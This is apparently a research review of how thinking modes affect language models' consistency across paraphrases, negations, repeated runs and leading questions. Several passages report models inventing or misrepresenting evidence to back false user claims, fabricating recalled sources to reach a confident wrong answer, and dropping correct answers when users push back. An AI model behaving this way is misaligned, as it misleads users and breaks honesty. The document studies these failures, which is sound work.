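The most informative questions would be ones that a model reliably gets wrong. Suppose it believes that book A is longer than book B, when B is in fact longer. Asked "Is it false that A is longer than B?", it should say No to be consistent with its belief, but the correct answer is Yes. If the model becomes more consistent on such questions, it becomes less accurate on the negation, so a gain in accuracy can't be mistaken for a gain in consistency.

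An experimenter could ask an open-weight model with a thinking mode several thousand obscure comparisons, many times each, with thinking off and on. They would keep the questions where the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time in both modes, then ask for the negation, the double negation and the reversed comparison in separate conversations. Rerunning the original questions would guard against having selected ones that the model got wrong by chance. Sampling should be equally random in both modes.

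The experimenter should choose base questions so that the model usually answers Yes to half and No to the other half, because a model that tends to answer No to every negation would otherwise look consistent. The experimenter should count "Cannot be determined" separately and avoid wordings that mean different things in traditional and modern logic. A matching set of questions that the model reliably gets right would show how well it handles each rewrite when it has the facts.

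If thinking makes a model apply logic to whatever it believes, then when it answers a question wrongly, it should more often give the matching wrong answer to the negation. If thinking only makes each answer more likely to be true, the model should answer more negations correctly and so contradict its wrong answers to the original questions more often. If the chain of thought justifies an answer that the wording has already suggested, the model should keep leaning towards the same word, Yes or No, on both the question and its negation, and argue for it each time.

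## Does thinking make answers less dependent on wording?

A paraphrase keeps the logic of a question the same, so a chain of thought has less to work out than with a negation or a contrapositive. In Gu and Chen's test, models handled the passive voice almost perfectly even without thinking. When a paraphrase does change an answer, the more likely causes are that the model read the question differently or recalled different facts. Faghih and colleagues tested paraphrases with thinking on and off in the same models, and found that thinking improved both accuracy and consistency on average. However, the improvement in accuracy would by itself produce most of the improvement in consistency.

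### The paraphrase experiment

Faghih and colleagues took questions from four existing tests. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MATH-500 has harder ones. To vary the paraphrases, they gave the model writing them either a tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as casual or formal. They checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning and discarded any that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. That left about eight paraphrases for each GSM8K question. They then ran six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with and without thinking, using deterministic decoding.

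Their measures pick up different things. Suppose a question has ten wordings, and a model is right on the original and on seven of the nine paraphrases:

- The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the result on the original wording differs from the most common result over all wordings. This question does not count as a mismatch.
- The disagreement rate is the share of questions with at least two different results. This question counts.
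- Accuracy on any wording includes this question, and accuracy on all wordings does not.
- Pairwise disagreement is the probability that two wordings drawn at random give different results. Here it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%.

A model's accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual results change. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA with the original wordings, and the same when Faghih and colleagues took its most common result for each question across all wordings. But its mismatch rate was 23.1%. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, and some results switched between a wrong answer and no answer, which does not affect accuracy.

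Some of the published disagreement rates are inconsistent. For Qwen3-32B without thinking on GSM8K, the main results give 16%, but the detailed results imply 29%. The higher figure is more plausible because pairwise disagreement was 9%, which requires mixed results on at least 17% of questions when each result can only be right or wrong. The rates of 15–17% mentioned earlier for five strong models on school mathematics come from the same main results and are probably too low; the detailed results put them at 27–29%. Pairwise disagreement does not have this problem and is easier to compare with a baseline.

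### How much does accuracy explain?

The table shows results averaged over the six model sizes, first with thinking off and then with it on. The baseline again assumes independent errors, so for mathematics it is 2p(1 − p), where p is accuracy over all wordings. The two factual tests have a third possible result, no answer, so their baseline is one minus the sum of the squared shares of the three results.

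| Test | Accuracy, all wordings | Mismatch rate | Pairwise disagreement | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.0% → 1.9% | 16.5% → 20.1% | 16.5% → 18.2% | 42% → 47% | 0.39 → 0.38 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% → 60.6% | 17.5% → 12.7% | 17.3% → 10.8% | 59% → 49% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| GSM8K | 81.0% → 87.9% | 7.8% → 5.4% | 13.3% → 9.8% | 28% → 21% | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| MATH-500 | 79.2% → 95.2% | 10.4% → 3.9% | 7.2% → 2.0% | 30% → 9% | 0.24 → 0.23 |

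On GSM8K, thinking reduced disagreement by about a quarter, and the baseline fell by the same proportion. The pattern also holds for individual models. Thinking raised the smallest model's accuracy from 58.3% to 78.4% and cut its pairwise disagreement from 23% to 16%, but the ratio of disagreement to baseline stayed at 0.47, as the accuracy view predicts. The MATH-500 results are similar, although disagreement with thinking on is so low that, given rounding in the published figures, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.28.

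GSM8K is also the fairest of the four comparisons, because Faghih and colleagues scored almost the same number of questions in both modes (962 and 965 for Qwen3-8B). Its weakness is that some of the paraphrases may be faulty. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they reviewed, and thinking can't fix a paraphrase that changes the question. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, mismatch rates fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 4.1% to 2.9% for Qwen3-32B without thinking. Faulty paraphrases may therefore make the benefit of thinking look smaller than it is in the strongest models. They matter much less for the smallest model, because most of its mismatches come from its own mistakes.

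TruthfulQA is the exception, because disagreement fell further than the baseline there and the ratio dropped in five of the six models. Qwen3-4B is the clearest example. Its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 64.3%, and because those figures are almost equally far from 50%, the baseline barely changed (from 47% to 46%) if we count answers only as right or not right. But the share of questions that the model got right in some wordings and not in others fell from 46% to 26%.

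Missing questions could explain part of that fall. Faghih and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B on 384 TruthfulQA questions without thinking but only 265 with it. A likely reason is their grading rule, which accepts a label only if at least three of four judge models agree on it, including the two strongest. Hard-to-grade answers would drop out, and they may also be the ones that change with the wording. But about 90% of the 119 missing questions would need mixed results to cancel the whole improvement, which seems unlikely. So thinking probably made this model's answers depend less on wording than its accuracy implies.

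One possible reason is that some wordings are more likely to trigger a misconception, and a chain of thought gives the model a chance to reject it whatever the wording. Averaged over the six model sizes, thinking raised the share of questions answered correctly under at least one wording from 60% to 70%, and the share answered correctly under every wording from 25% to 48%, so the models mostly became more reliable on questions they could already get right in some form.

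### Obscure facts

Thinking showed no benefit on SimpleQA, where the models rarely knew the answer. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the original wordings fell from 4.2% to 3.8%. Among questions it got right in the original wording, its flip rate rose from 32.6% (14 of about 43 questions) to 40.6% (13 of about 32). These samples are too small to show whether thinking affected the flip rate.

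Most of the disagreement on SimpleQA is between a wrong answer and no answer. Thinking made some models decline to answer more often and others less often, depending on their size. The smallest model declined 96% of the time without thinking and 46% with it, and its mismatch rate rose from 9% to 28%. Qwen3-14B declined more often with thinking, up from 35% to 62%, and its mismatch rate rose from 16% to 19%. When the baseline is adjusted for these shifts, the average ratio hardly changes.

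Faghih and colleagues also tested another way to use tokens before an answer, having seven models write several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. This should help if restating a question in familiar terms makes the fact easier to recall. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, but several also gave many more wrong ones. Qwen3-8B went from 2.7% correct and 48.3% incorrect to 4.0% correct and 76.3% incorrect. It was right on about 5% of the questions it attempted either way, so it was mainly guessing more often. The researchers did not measure whether writing paraphrases first made answers more consistent across wordings.

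Thinking may help more when irrelevant text is added to a question than when the question is reworded. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) adds such text and compares GPT-4.1's answers with and without an instruction to think step by step. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the instruction raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 81.2% but cut the paper's instability score from 4.3 to 1.3. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by less than two points and instability fell from 3.1 to 1.7. The small gains in accuracy probably don't explain such large drops in instability. But GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, so the comparison is between two prompts. Ignoring irrelevant text is also a different task from recognizing a reworded question, and a model can do it just by restating the question without that text in its chain of thought.

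The results for other tasks are mixed. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that judge a robot's performance from images and a written instruction. Reasoning made the scores of Qwen3-VL, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive to how the instruction was worded, but made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, all five model families gave matching verdicts on at least nine in ten pairs of paraphrased moral dilemmas, with or without thinking.

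### Repeating the same question

Models can also give different answers when the wording stays the same. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) measured this with 100 short brainteasers. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there. Tang defines consistency as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in every run, so a question that the model always gets wrong lowers its consistency score.

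| Model | Thinking | Accuracy | Correct in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 80.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 70.7% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 74.0% | 64.0% |

With thinking, Claude got three more questions right in every run, but there is no sign that it gave a mix of right and wrong answers to fewer questions. The paper describes ten runs of each question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three, which lets us estimate how many questions received mixed answers. Without thinking, Claude gave 232 correct answers, and 213 of them came from the 71 questions it always got right. The other 19 must have come from questions it got right once or twice, so there were between 10 and 19 such questions. With thinking, the same calculation again leaves 19 answers, and so the same range.

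GPT-5.4's answers may have varied more with thinking. The same calculation gives 12 to 23 mixed questions without thinking and 15 to 30 with it. Thinking increased the number of correct answers by ten but made the model fully reliable on only one more question.

Tang also translated the questions into Chinese, which changes the wording more than a paraphrase does. Thinking raised both models' accuracy in English but lowered it in Chinese, from 83.3% to 80.0% for Claude and from 70.7% to 65.7% for GPT-5.4. With only 100 questions, these differences could be partly noise, but they don't support the idea that thinking makes a model's answers more consistent across languages.

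Within single categories, thinking had larger effects, some positive and some negative. It raised Claude's accuracy by 33 points on questions about what a speaker really wants, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 27 points on simple physics questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy also fell by 13 points on questions with nested negations and exceptions, whereas Gu and Chen found a large improvement on nested negation in the same model. But each category has only five questions, so a 13-point change is two answers out of 15.

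### When the wording assumes an answer

The wording of a question can also reveal what the person asking believes. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built requests around about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appears at five levels of presupposition. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the levels are:

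- a neutral request to verify where it lies
- a remark that the user has heard it lies to the east, with a request for more information
- a statement that this is widely accepted, with a request for further evidence
- a request for help with an article confirming it, because the user has found credible sources
- an instruction to compile a report confirming it

The later requests ask for a different kind of text, so these are not paraphrases. But the location of the Sphinx does not depend on the request, so a model that knows it should reject the claim at every level. The researchers had another model judge whether each response agreed with the claim, disagreed or was neutral. Its labels closely matched those of human annotators. The table shows how often each model rejected false claims, with thinking off and then on. For GPT-5 Mini, "off" means minimal effort.

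| Model | Neutral question | Claim called widely accepted | Instruction to write a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.7% → 78.8% | 47.9% → 63.4% | 15.5% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7% → 80.0% | 61.7% → 69.5% | 36.5% → 55.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.2% → 78.9% | 65.1% → 67.9% | 46.5% → 52.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2% → 79.2% | 63.2% → 66.7% | 54.3% → 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.7% → 84.7% | 74.7% → 74.5% | 57.2% → 60.7% |
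| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% → 84.0% | 74.6% → 76.4% | 45.3% → 58.8% |

Even with thinking, every model rejected far fewer false claims when the user demanded a report than when the user asked a neutral question, but the average drop was 28 points, compared with 35 without thinking. GPT-5 Mini rejected 79.2% of false claims at the neutral level in both modes, yet thinking reduced its drop from 25 points to 16, so a general gain in accuracy cannot explain its improvement. The model also did not simply become more inclined to disagree under pressure, because the same change of wording had less effect on how often it accepted true claims too.

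Almost all of this benefit appears when the user asks for an article or a report. When the question called the claim widely accepted instead of using neutral wording, the average fall was 12.5 points without thinking and 11.2 with it, and the fall was larger with thinking in Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thinking may therefore help a model decide whether to follow an instruction to support something false, but do little to stop a leading question from influencing its verdict.

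Overall accuracy can hide the influence of wording. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's accuracy over all claims was 68.2% at the neutral level of presupposition and 67.3% at the strongest. But between those levels, its accuracy fell by 25 points on false claims and rose by 24 on true ones, because it agreed more with whatever the user assumed.

Thinking also made the models less likely to give a neutral response. That improved accuracy when they took the right side, but a model that follows the user's assumption will also hedge less. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3-32B had supported false claims, along with the chains of thought behind them. The chains expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. In most of those, the model then made a small factual error while gathering support and built on it until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43% of the 240 cases,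 the model selected or misrepresented evidence to favor the claim, and in about 12% it invented evidence. These chains resemble rationalizations, but the user had often asked for supporting evidence, so the models may sometimes have been following instructions.

Models can also abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged correct answers eight times in a row, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or the suggestion of a specific wrong answer. Seven of nine reasoning models were right in 95–99% of their later replies, compared with 91.3% for the non-reasoning GPT-4o. The other two did worse than GPT-4o, with DeepSeek R1 at 89.9% and Claude 4.5 at 86.3%, although Claude had the highest accuracy before the challenges began. Suggesting a wrong answer was among the most effective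 challenges for every model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking, because the models differ in other ways too, and differences between models can be very large. In *Who Flips?* (2026), the share of correct answers that models abandoned after reading a counterargument ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. Telling a model to reconsider does not necessarily help. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told the older Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again", and its accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 40.7% to as low as 30.1%.

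### Separating wording from chance

Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, which cannot show how much of the disagreement is due to wording, because a long chain of thought can magnify a trivial difference near its start. If a model is undecided about a question, any change to the prompt might change its answer, and adding a comma could do so as easily as paraphrasing. Thinking could reduce the systematic influence of wording but leave the disagreement caused by such trivial differences unchanged, or make it worse.

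An experimenter could separate the two by sampling each wording many times. Let pⱼ be the probability that a model answers wording j correctly. Two samples from that wording disagree about correctness with probability 2pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Two samples from different wordings disagree more often, on average, by

2Var(pⱼ),

where Var(pⱼ) is the variance of pⱼ across the wordings. If wording makes no difference to the model, this excess is zero, however often the model changes its mind. If the model is always right on half the wordings and always wrong on the other half, all of the disagreement is due to wording.

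The test would use an open-weight model with a thinking mode, the same sampling settings in both modes, and perhaps 500 questions with ten wordings each. People would check every paraphrase, and the experimenter would score the same questions in both modes, including those the model declines to answer. Taking 20 samples per wording in each mode would give 200,000 answers. The experimenter would use half the samples to identify questions on which thinking leaves average accuracy unchanged, and the other half to measure the excess on those questions. Using separate halves avoids selecting questions that looked unchanged only by chance.

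The excess should fall even on these questions if thinking makes answers less dependent on wording, and stay the same if the whole benefit comes from accuracy. Another set of wordings could hint at a particular answer, as the presupposition study did, but always ask for the same kind of reply. If the model's answer moved towards each hint as much with thinking as without, and its reasoning defended the hinted answer each time, the model would be using thinking to argue for answers that the wording had suggested.

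## Does more thinking keep helping?

Making a chain of thought longer can help much less than turning thinking on. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested GPT-5 on obscure factual questions from SimpleQA. GPT-5 got 20.1% right with minimal effort, which produced no reasoning tokens, and 41.4% with low effort. Beyond low effort, its score stayed at around 52% with ten times as much reasoning, on a scale where a wrong answer counts as worse than a refusal.

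If thinking helps because the model works through the logic, gains in consistency should level off too. More thinking might even add contradictions if it leads a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

### Knowledge questions

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models without access to search. Besides SimpleQA, they used FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up, and FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts ("What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?"). They raised the effort level of the OpenAI and Grok models and the token budget of the Gemini and Claude models. For the Qwen3 and small DeepSeek models, they added the word "Wait" each time a model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times. They instructed most of the models to answer only if they were sure.

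Accuracy changed little in most models. o4-mini's reasoning grew more than eightfold with almost no effect on any of the three tests. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gained 3–5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort but did not improve further at high effort.

The share of questions answered wrongly changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points in GPT-5, 12 in o3-mini, over 15 in GPT-5 mini and 25 in gpt-oss-20b. It fell by 4 points in Grok-3 mini and by over 12 in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Both the rises and the falls came mainly from changes in how willing the models were to answer. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer 95.0% of the questions it newly got wrong at high effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined to answer in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest.

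Answering more questions also gives a model more chances to contradict itself. Suppose a model answers a random half of all questions and contradicts itself on 30% of the pairs where it answers both. It then contradicts itself on 7.5% of all pairs. If longer thinking led it to answer 90% of questions, that figure would rise to 24%, even though the model was no worse at any question. Something like this probably explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted itself more with 64,000 tokens than with 1,024.

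The two Gemini 2.5 models were the main exceptions on accuracy. Both gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but they gained nothing further at 2,048. The 256-token budget often cut their reasoning short. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, its summarized reasoning stopped at her new birth year, 1958, and it answered Harold Macmillan. With 512, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

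No such calculation helps with an isolated fact that the model never learned. Zhao and colleagues express this in information theory. For a given question, let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes and R its final answer. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. If the weights contain nothing about a person's birthday, no amount of writing will recover it. Searching can get around this limit. On a test of questions that are hard to research, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without one, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left its accuracy unchanged and raised its wrong answers by over 10 points.

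The limit applies only to accuracy. A model with no information about a person's birthday could still be perfectly consistent over repeats by answering January 1 every time, or it could give a new date each time.

### From "maybe" to "fairly sure"

A longer chain of reasoning can lead a model to give a guess as its answer, as one of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows. They asked gpt-oss-20b when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The correct answer is 1993. At low effort, the model listed 2011, 2012 and 2014 as possibilities and favored 2012, but answered that it did not know.

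At high effort, it first suggested 2008 and 2004, and then wrote that AAAI had recognized him "maybe in 2005". After that, 2005 kept returning with more support each time:

- The model wrote that it recalled reading a sentence announcing his fellowship in 2005, but wanted to confirm it.
- It imagined that his CV might list the award under 2005, and took this as agreement.
- It wrote that the list of Fellows on the AAAI website included him under 2005.
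- It concluded, "I'm fairly sure it's 2005", and gave that as its answer.

The model could not look at a CV or a website, so none of this was new evidence. But its guesses stay in the text it builds on, so it can later use a guess as if it were a recalled fact. The chain also included the claim that AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct year.

Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. It is not quite rationalization, because nothing suggests the model had settled on 2005 before it began reasoning. The low-effort chain leaned towards 2012 and the high-effort one started with 2008, so the chain may have determined the answer. If so, another long chain might lead to a different year with equal confidence. In that case, more thinking would replace "I don't know" with confident answers that conflict from run to run. One run at each effort level cannot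 show whether that happens.

Zhao and colleagues also report that in gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. They take this to mean that the model reached its wrong answers earlier. But the high-effort chains were more than eight times as long, so 17.2% of a high-effort chain is roughly three times as many tokens as 45.7% of a low-effort one. The wrong answers probably appeared later at high effort, after many of the low-effort chains would already have ended.

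### Past the natural end

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made three small models reason for longer about mathematics by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with "Wait" each time they were about to stop. DeepSeek had trained these models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate R1. On school mathematics problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other models and tests.

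The researchers argue that even the early gains were an illusion caused by more varied answers. In their model, answers lie along a line in a bell curve, and the reward is another bell curve around the correct answer. If d is the distance between the two centers and s is the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is proportional to

s^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2s).

This is highest when s = d². A model whose typical answer is wrong therefore does better at first as its answers spread out, because more of them land near the target. Once s exceeds d², spreading them further makes it do worse, because too many land elsewhere.

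The analogy is loose, because a math answer that is nearly right still counts as wrong. A simpler explanation of the early gain is that the first "Wait" gives the model a chance to find a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues show that accuracy and variation rose together at first, but not that one caused the other.

Their measure of variation is also of little use for judging consistency across repeated runs. They fixed one chain of reasoning, sampled several answers after it, and calculated the entropy of those answers, which is zero if they are all the same and grows as they spread out. If two separate chains each led consistently to a different answer, this measure would not detect the conflict. It may also count differences that don't matter. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.02 to 3.0, while its accuracy fell only from 83.2% to 78.3%. With that many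 right answers, an average entropy of 3.0 would require more than a thousand different wrong answers to at least some of the questions, so the figure probably includes different wordings of the same answer.

Other researchers have also found that accuracy can fall as reasoning gets longer. Zhao and colleagues cite two such papers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) suggests that longer reasoning may reinforce problematic patterns instead of correcting them. Wu and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy first rises and then falls as the chain gets longer, partly because errors accumulate. In the earlier example, where each step reverses a truth value with 90% reliability, the result would be right only 55% of the time after ten steps.

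### Bias and variance

A model can fail by giving the same wrong answer every time or by giving different answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with the formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. The researchers use several versions of the formula, and the easiest to follow is the Brier score. It represents an answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and adds up the squared differences. If A is correct, a model that answers B has an error of (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Suppose three models answer the same question many times:

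| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |
| A half the time, B half the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50% |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 90% |

The variance is the better guide to consistency. For single answers scored this way, it equals the probability that two repeats disagree, which is 50% for the second model and 18% for the third. The last column, which Hägele and colleagues call "error-incoherence", is the variance share, which equals that probability divided by twice the error rate. It can rise because answers disagree more or because there are fewer errors, so it does not measure how inconsistent a model is. The third model has the highest share even though it is far more consistent over repeats than the second.

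### Hard questions and larger budgets

Hägele and colleagues report that the longer models reason, the more of their error comes from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. But they examined reasoning length in three ways, with conflicting results.

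The variance share was higher for questions on which the models usually produced longer chains of reasoning. The models were also less accurate on those questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. A model may miss an easy question because of a fixed misconception and a hard one because it is guessing. In that case, difficulty would cause both the longer chains and the more varied answers.

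They then split the chains for each question at the median length. The longer half had a substantially higher variance share but about the same accuracy, which means the longer chains disagreed more with one another. The pattern also held in a programming test, where length was measured by the number of actions. Comparing chains for the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not show that length caused the disagreement. A chain may be long because the model made a mistake or went back and forth between two options.

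Finally, the researchers set the reasoning length themselves, using three effort levels for the OpenAI models and budgets from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered the variance share in every model except Claude. Since the models also made fewer errors, their answers probably agreed more across repeated runs. This comparison shows what happens when a user asks for more thinking, and it goes against the paper's main message.

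The fall in variance share is also weak evidence that consistency improved by more than accuracy alone would explain. For questions with two possible answers, the variance share equals accuracy times the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected if errors were independent. If accuracy rises and the share falls, that ratio must have fallen. However, GPQA has four options, the change was small, and the remaining errors may be on the hardest questions.

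Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they give a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself, but their own check on this was inconclusive. They measured the density of the word "Wait" in Qwen3's chains and found no clear link with the variance share on GPQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a higher density went with a higher variance share.

The natural length of a reasoning chain is a poor guide to success in other tasks too. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models followed precise instructions such as "no commas". With thinking on, the correlation between chain length and success was about −0.10 for instructions that needed planning or counting, +0.18 for those that depended on exact form, and close to zero for the rest. He grouped the instructions after seeing how thinking affected them, so the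 difference between the groups may partly result from the grouping.

### One long chain or several short ones

A user can divide extra tokens among several chains instead of using them all in one. Ghosal and colleagues found a large advantage in doing so. On the school mathematics problems, a single chain extended to about 16,000 tokens lowered the smallest model's accuracy by nearly 12 points, whereas a majority vote over shorter chains with the same total raised it by 10.1. But they made the single chain continue long after the model would have stopped, so it was a weak baseline.

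*Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller and less reliable advantage on difficult competition mathematics. The table shows accuracy with a total budget of 24,000 thinking tokens. The voting method used three chains of 8,000 tokens. In the summary method, the model made three attempts with 6,000 tokens each, then used another 6,000 to read them and write a final answer.

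| Model | Competition | One chain | Vote | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2024 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2024 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 2024 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 2025 | 33.3% | 46.7% | 33.3% |

Voting beat a single chain twice, lost twice and tied twice. Summarizing won three times and never lost, but it helped only the Qwen3 models. One problem is worth 3.3 points for 2024 and 6.7 for 2025, so voting lost by just one problem each time. Iacobacci and colleagues also suspect that their program sometimes failed to extract the answers for the vote.

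The methods may also have used slightly different amounts of compute. The researchers treated each budget as a minimum and used "Wait" to reach it, so a model could exceed it, and with three chains it could do so three times. They also sampled at random for voting and summarizing but not for the single chain.

*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) describes longer chains and parallel chains as complementary, and the summary method combines them. Unlike a vote, the summary method lets the model compare the arguments and choose one that most attempts did not produce.

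Voting has a more predictable effect on consistency across repeated answers. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from groups of up to 32 o4-mini answers, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, and the bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces scatter but doesn't correct stable wrong answers, so voting would not fix the salt-flat contradiction.

On knowledge questions, voting also made models more cautious. When Zhao and colleagues took a vote over 15 chains, all five models they tested this way gave fewer wrong answers, and accuracy changed little for most. The share of wrong answers fell by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and by over 15 points for a DeepSeek model. In most cases, the vote replaced a wrong answer with a refusal. One would expect this if wrong guesses scatter over many dates or names, leaving "I don't know" as the most common response.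 A single chain lacks this check because the model has access only to the guesses it has already written.

### Measuring contradictions at several budgets

Hägele and colleagues measured how much models' answers varied at three to five levels of thinking, but only across repeated runs and changes to the worked examples. Their results do not show whether more thinking makes a model's answers agree across paraphrases, negations or reversed comparisons. Arcuschin and colleagues did test reversed comparisons, but at only two levels of thinking.

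An experiment could fill this gap by testing an open-weight model that has several effort levels. It would use perhaps 300 question families, each with an original question, a paraphrase, a negation and a reversed comparison. Half the families would require comparing obscure facts, and half would require only logic, with every necessary premise stated in the question. Collecting 20 answers to each version at each of five effort levels would produce 120,000 answers.

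The experimenter should compare the same questions across effort levels, not long and short chains within one level, since the model may have written more when it got into difficulty. To isolate the effect of length, the experimenter could cut the longest chains at several points and ask for an answer at each. An effort level can also change how willing a model is to answer, so the experimenter should count contradictions twice, once over all pairs and once over only the pairs the model answers at every level. Comparing one long chain with a majority vote over short chains with the same total number of tokens would show whether the long chain does anything that repetition does not.

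If thinking removes contradictions by working through the logic, contradictions on the logic questions should fall quickly, both in number and relative to the baseline, and the number should level off once the reasoning is long enough to cover the steps. If thinking helps only by making answers more accurate, the ratio to the baseline should stay roughly constant at every thinking budget. If longer reasoning mainly builds support for early guesses, contradictions between obscure facts should increase with the thinking budget, even among pairs the model always answers, and the invented details should change to suit each version of the question.

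## What happens when no answer is correct?

Nobody can grade a model's answers as right or wrong on some questions, such as whether a surrogate mother may change her mind and keep the child, many other moral dilemmas, and which of two gambles is preferable. Extended reasoning cannot make these answers more accurate, so if it still makes them more consistent, improved accuracy does not fully explain its effect on consistency.

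The evidence is mixed. Ordinary models gave opinions that varied more from run to run when researchers prompted them to reason. Thinking modes barely changed moral verdicts, but they made preferences more consistent with one another in most of the models tested.

A model can also become more consistent on such questions for uninteresting reasons. It may start giving neutral answers, or it may adopt a rule, such as always choosing the higher expected payoff, that turns a question of taste into one with a right answer.

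### Opinions

Kour, Nakash and colleagues at IBM surveyed ten models on 20 topics, from abortion and free speech to sports, in *Think Again!* (2025). Each topic had 12 to 38 questions, mostly answered on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and models could refuse. The researchers asked every question five times in each of three ways, with the model answering directly, reasoning first, or reviewing its reasoning and reconsidering. These were ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

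To measure agreement between repeats, Kour and colleagues give each answer a value p from −1 to 1. Neutral is 0, and "agree" and "disagree" lie half a point on either side. If a model gives k valid answers to a question, its score is

r = 1 − ½ · (average of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs of answers).

Suppose a model agrees four times and disagrees once. Four of the ten pairs of answers differ by 1 and the other six match, so the average difference is 0.4 and the score is 0.8. A model that picked one of the five opinions at random each time would score 0.6 on average, so small differences near the top of the scale matter more than they seem to.

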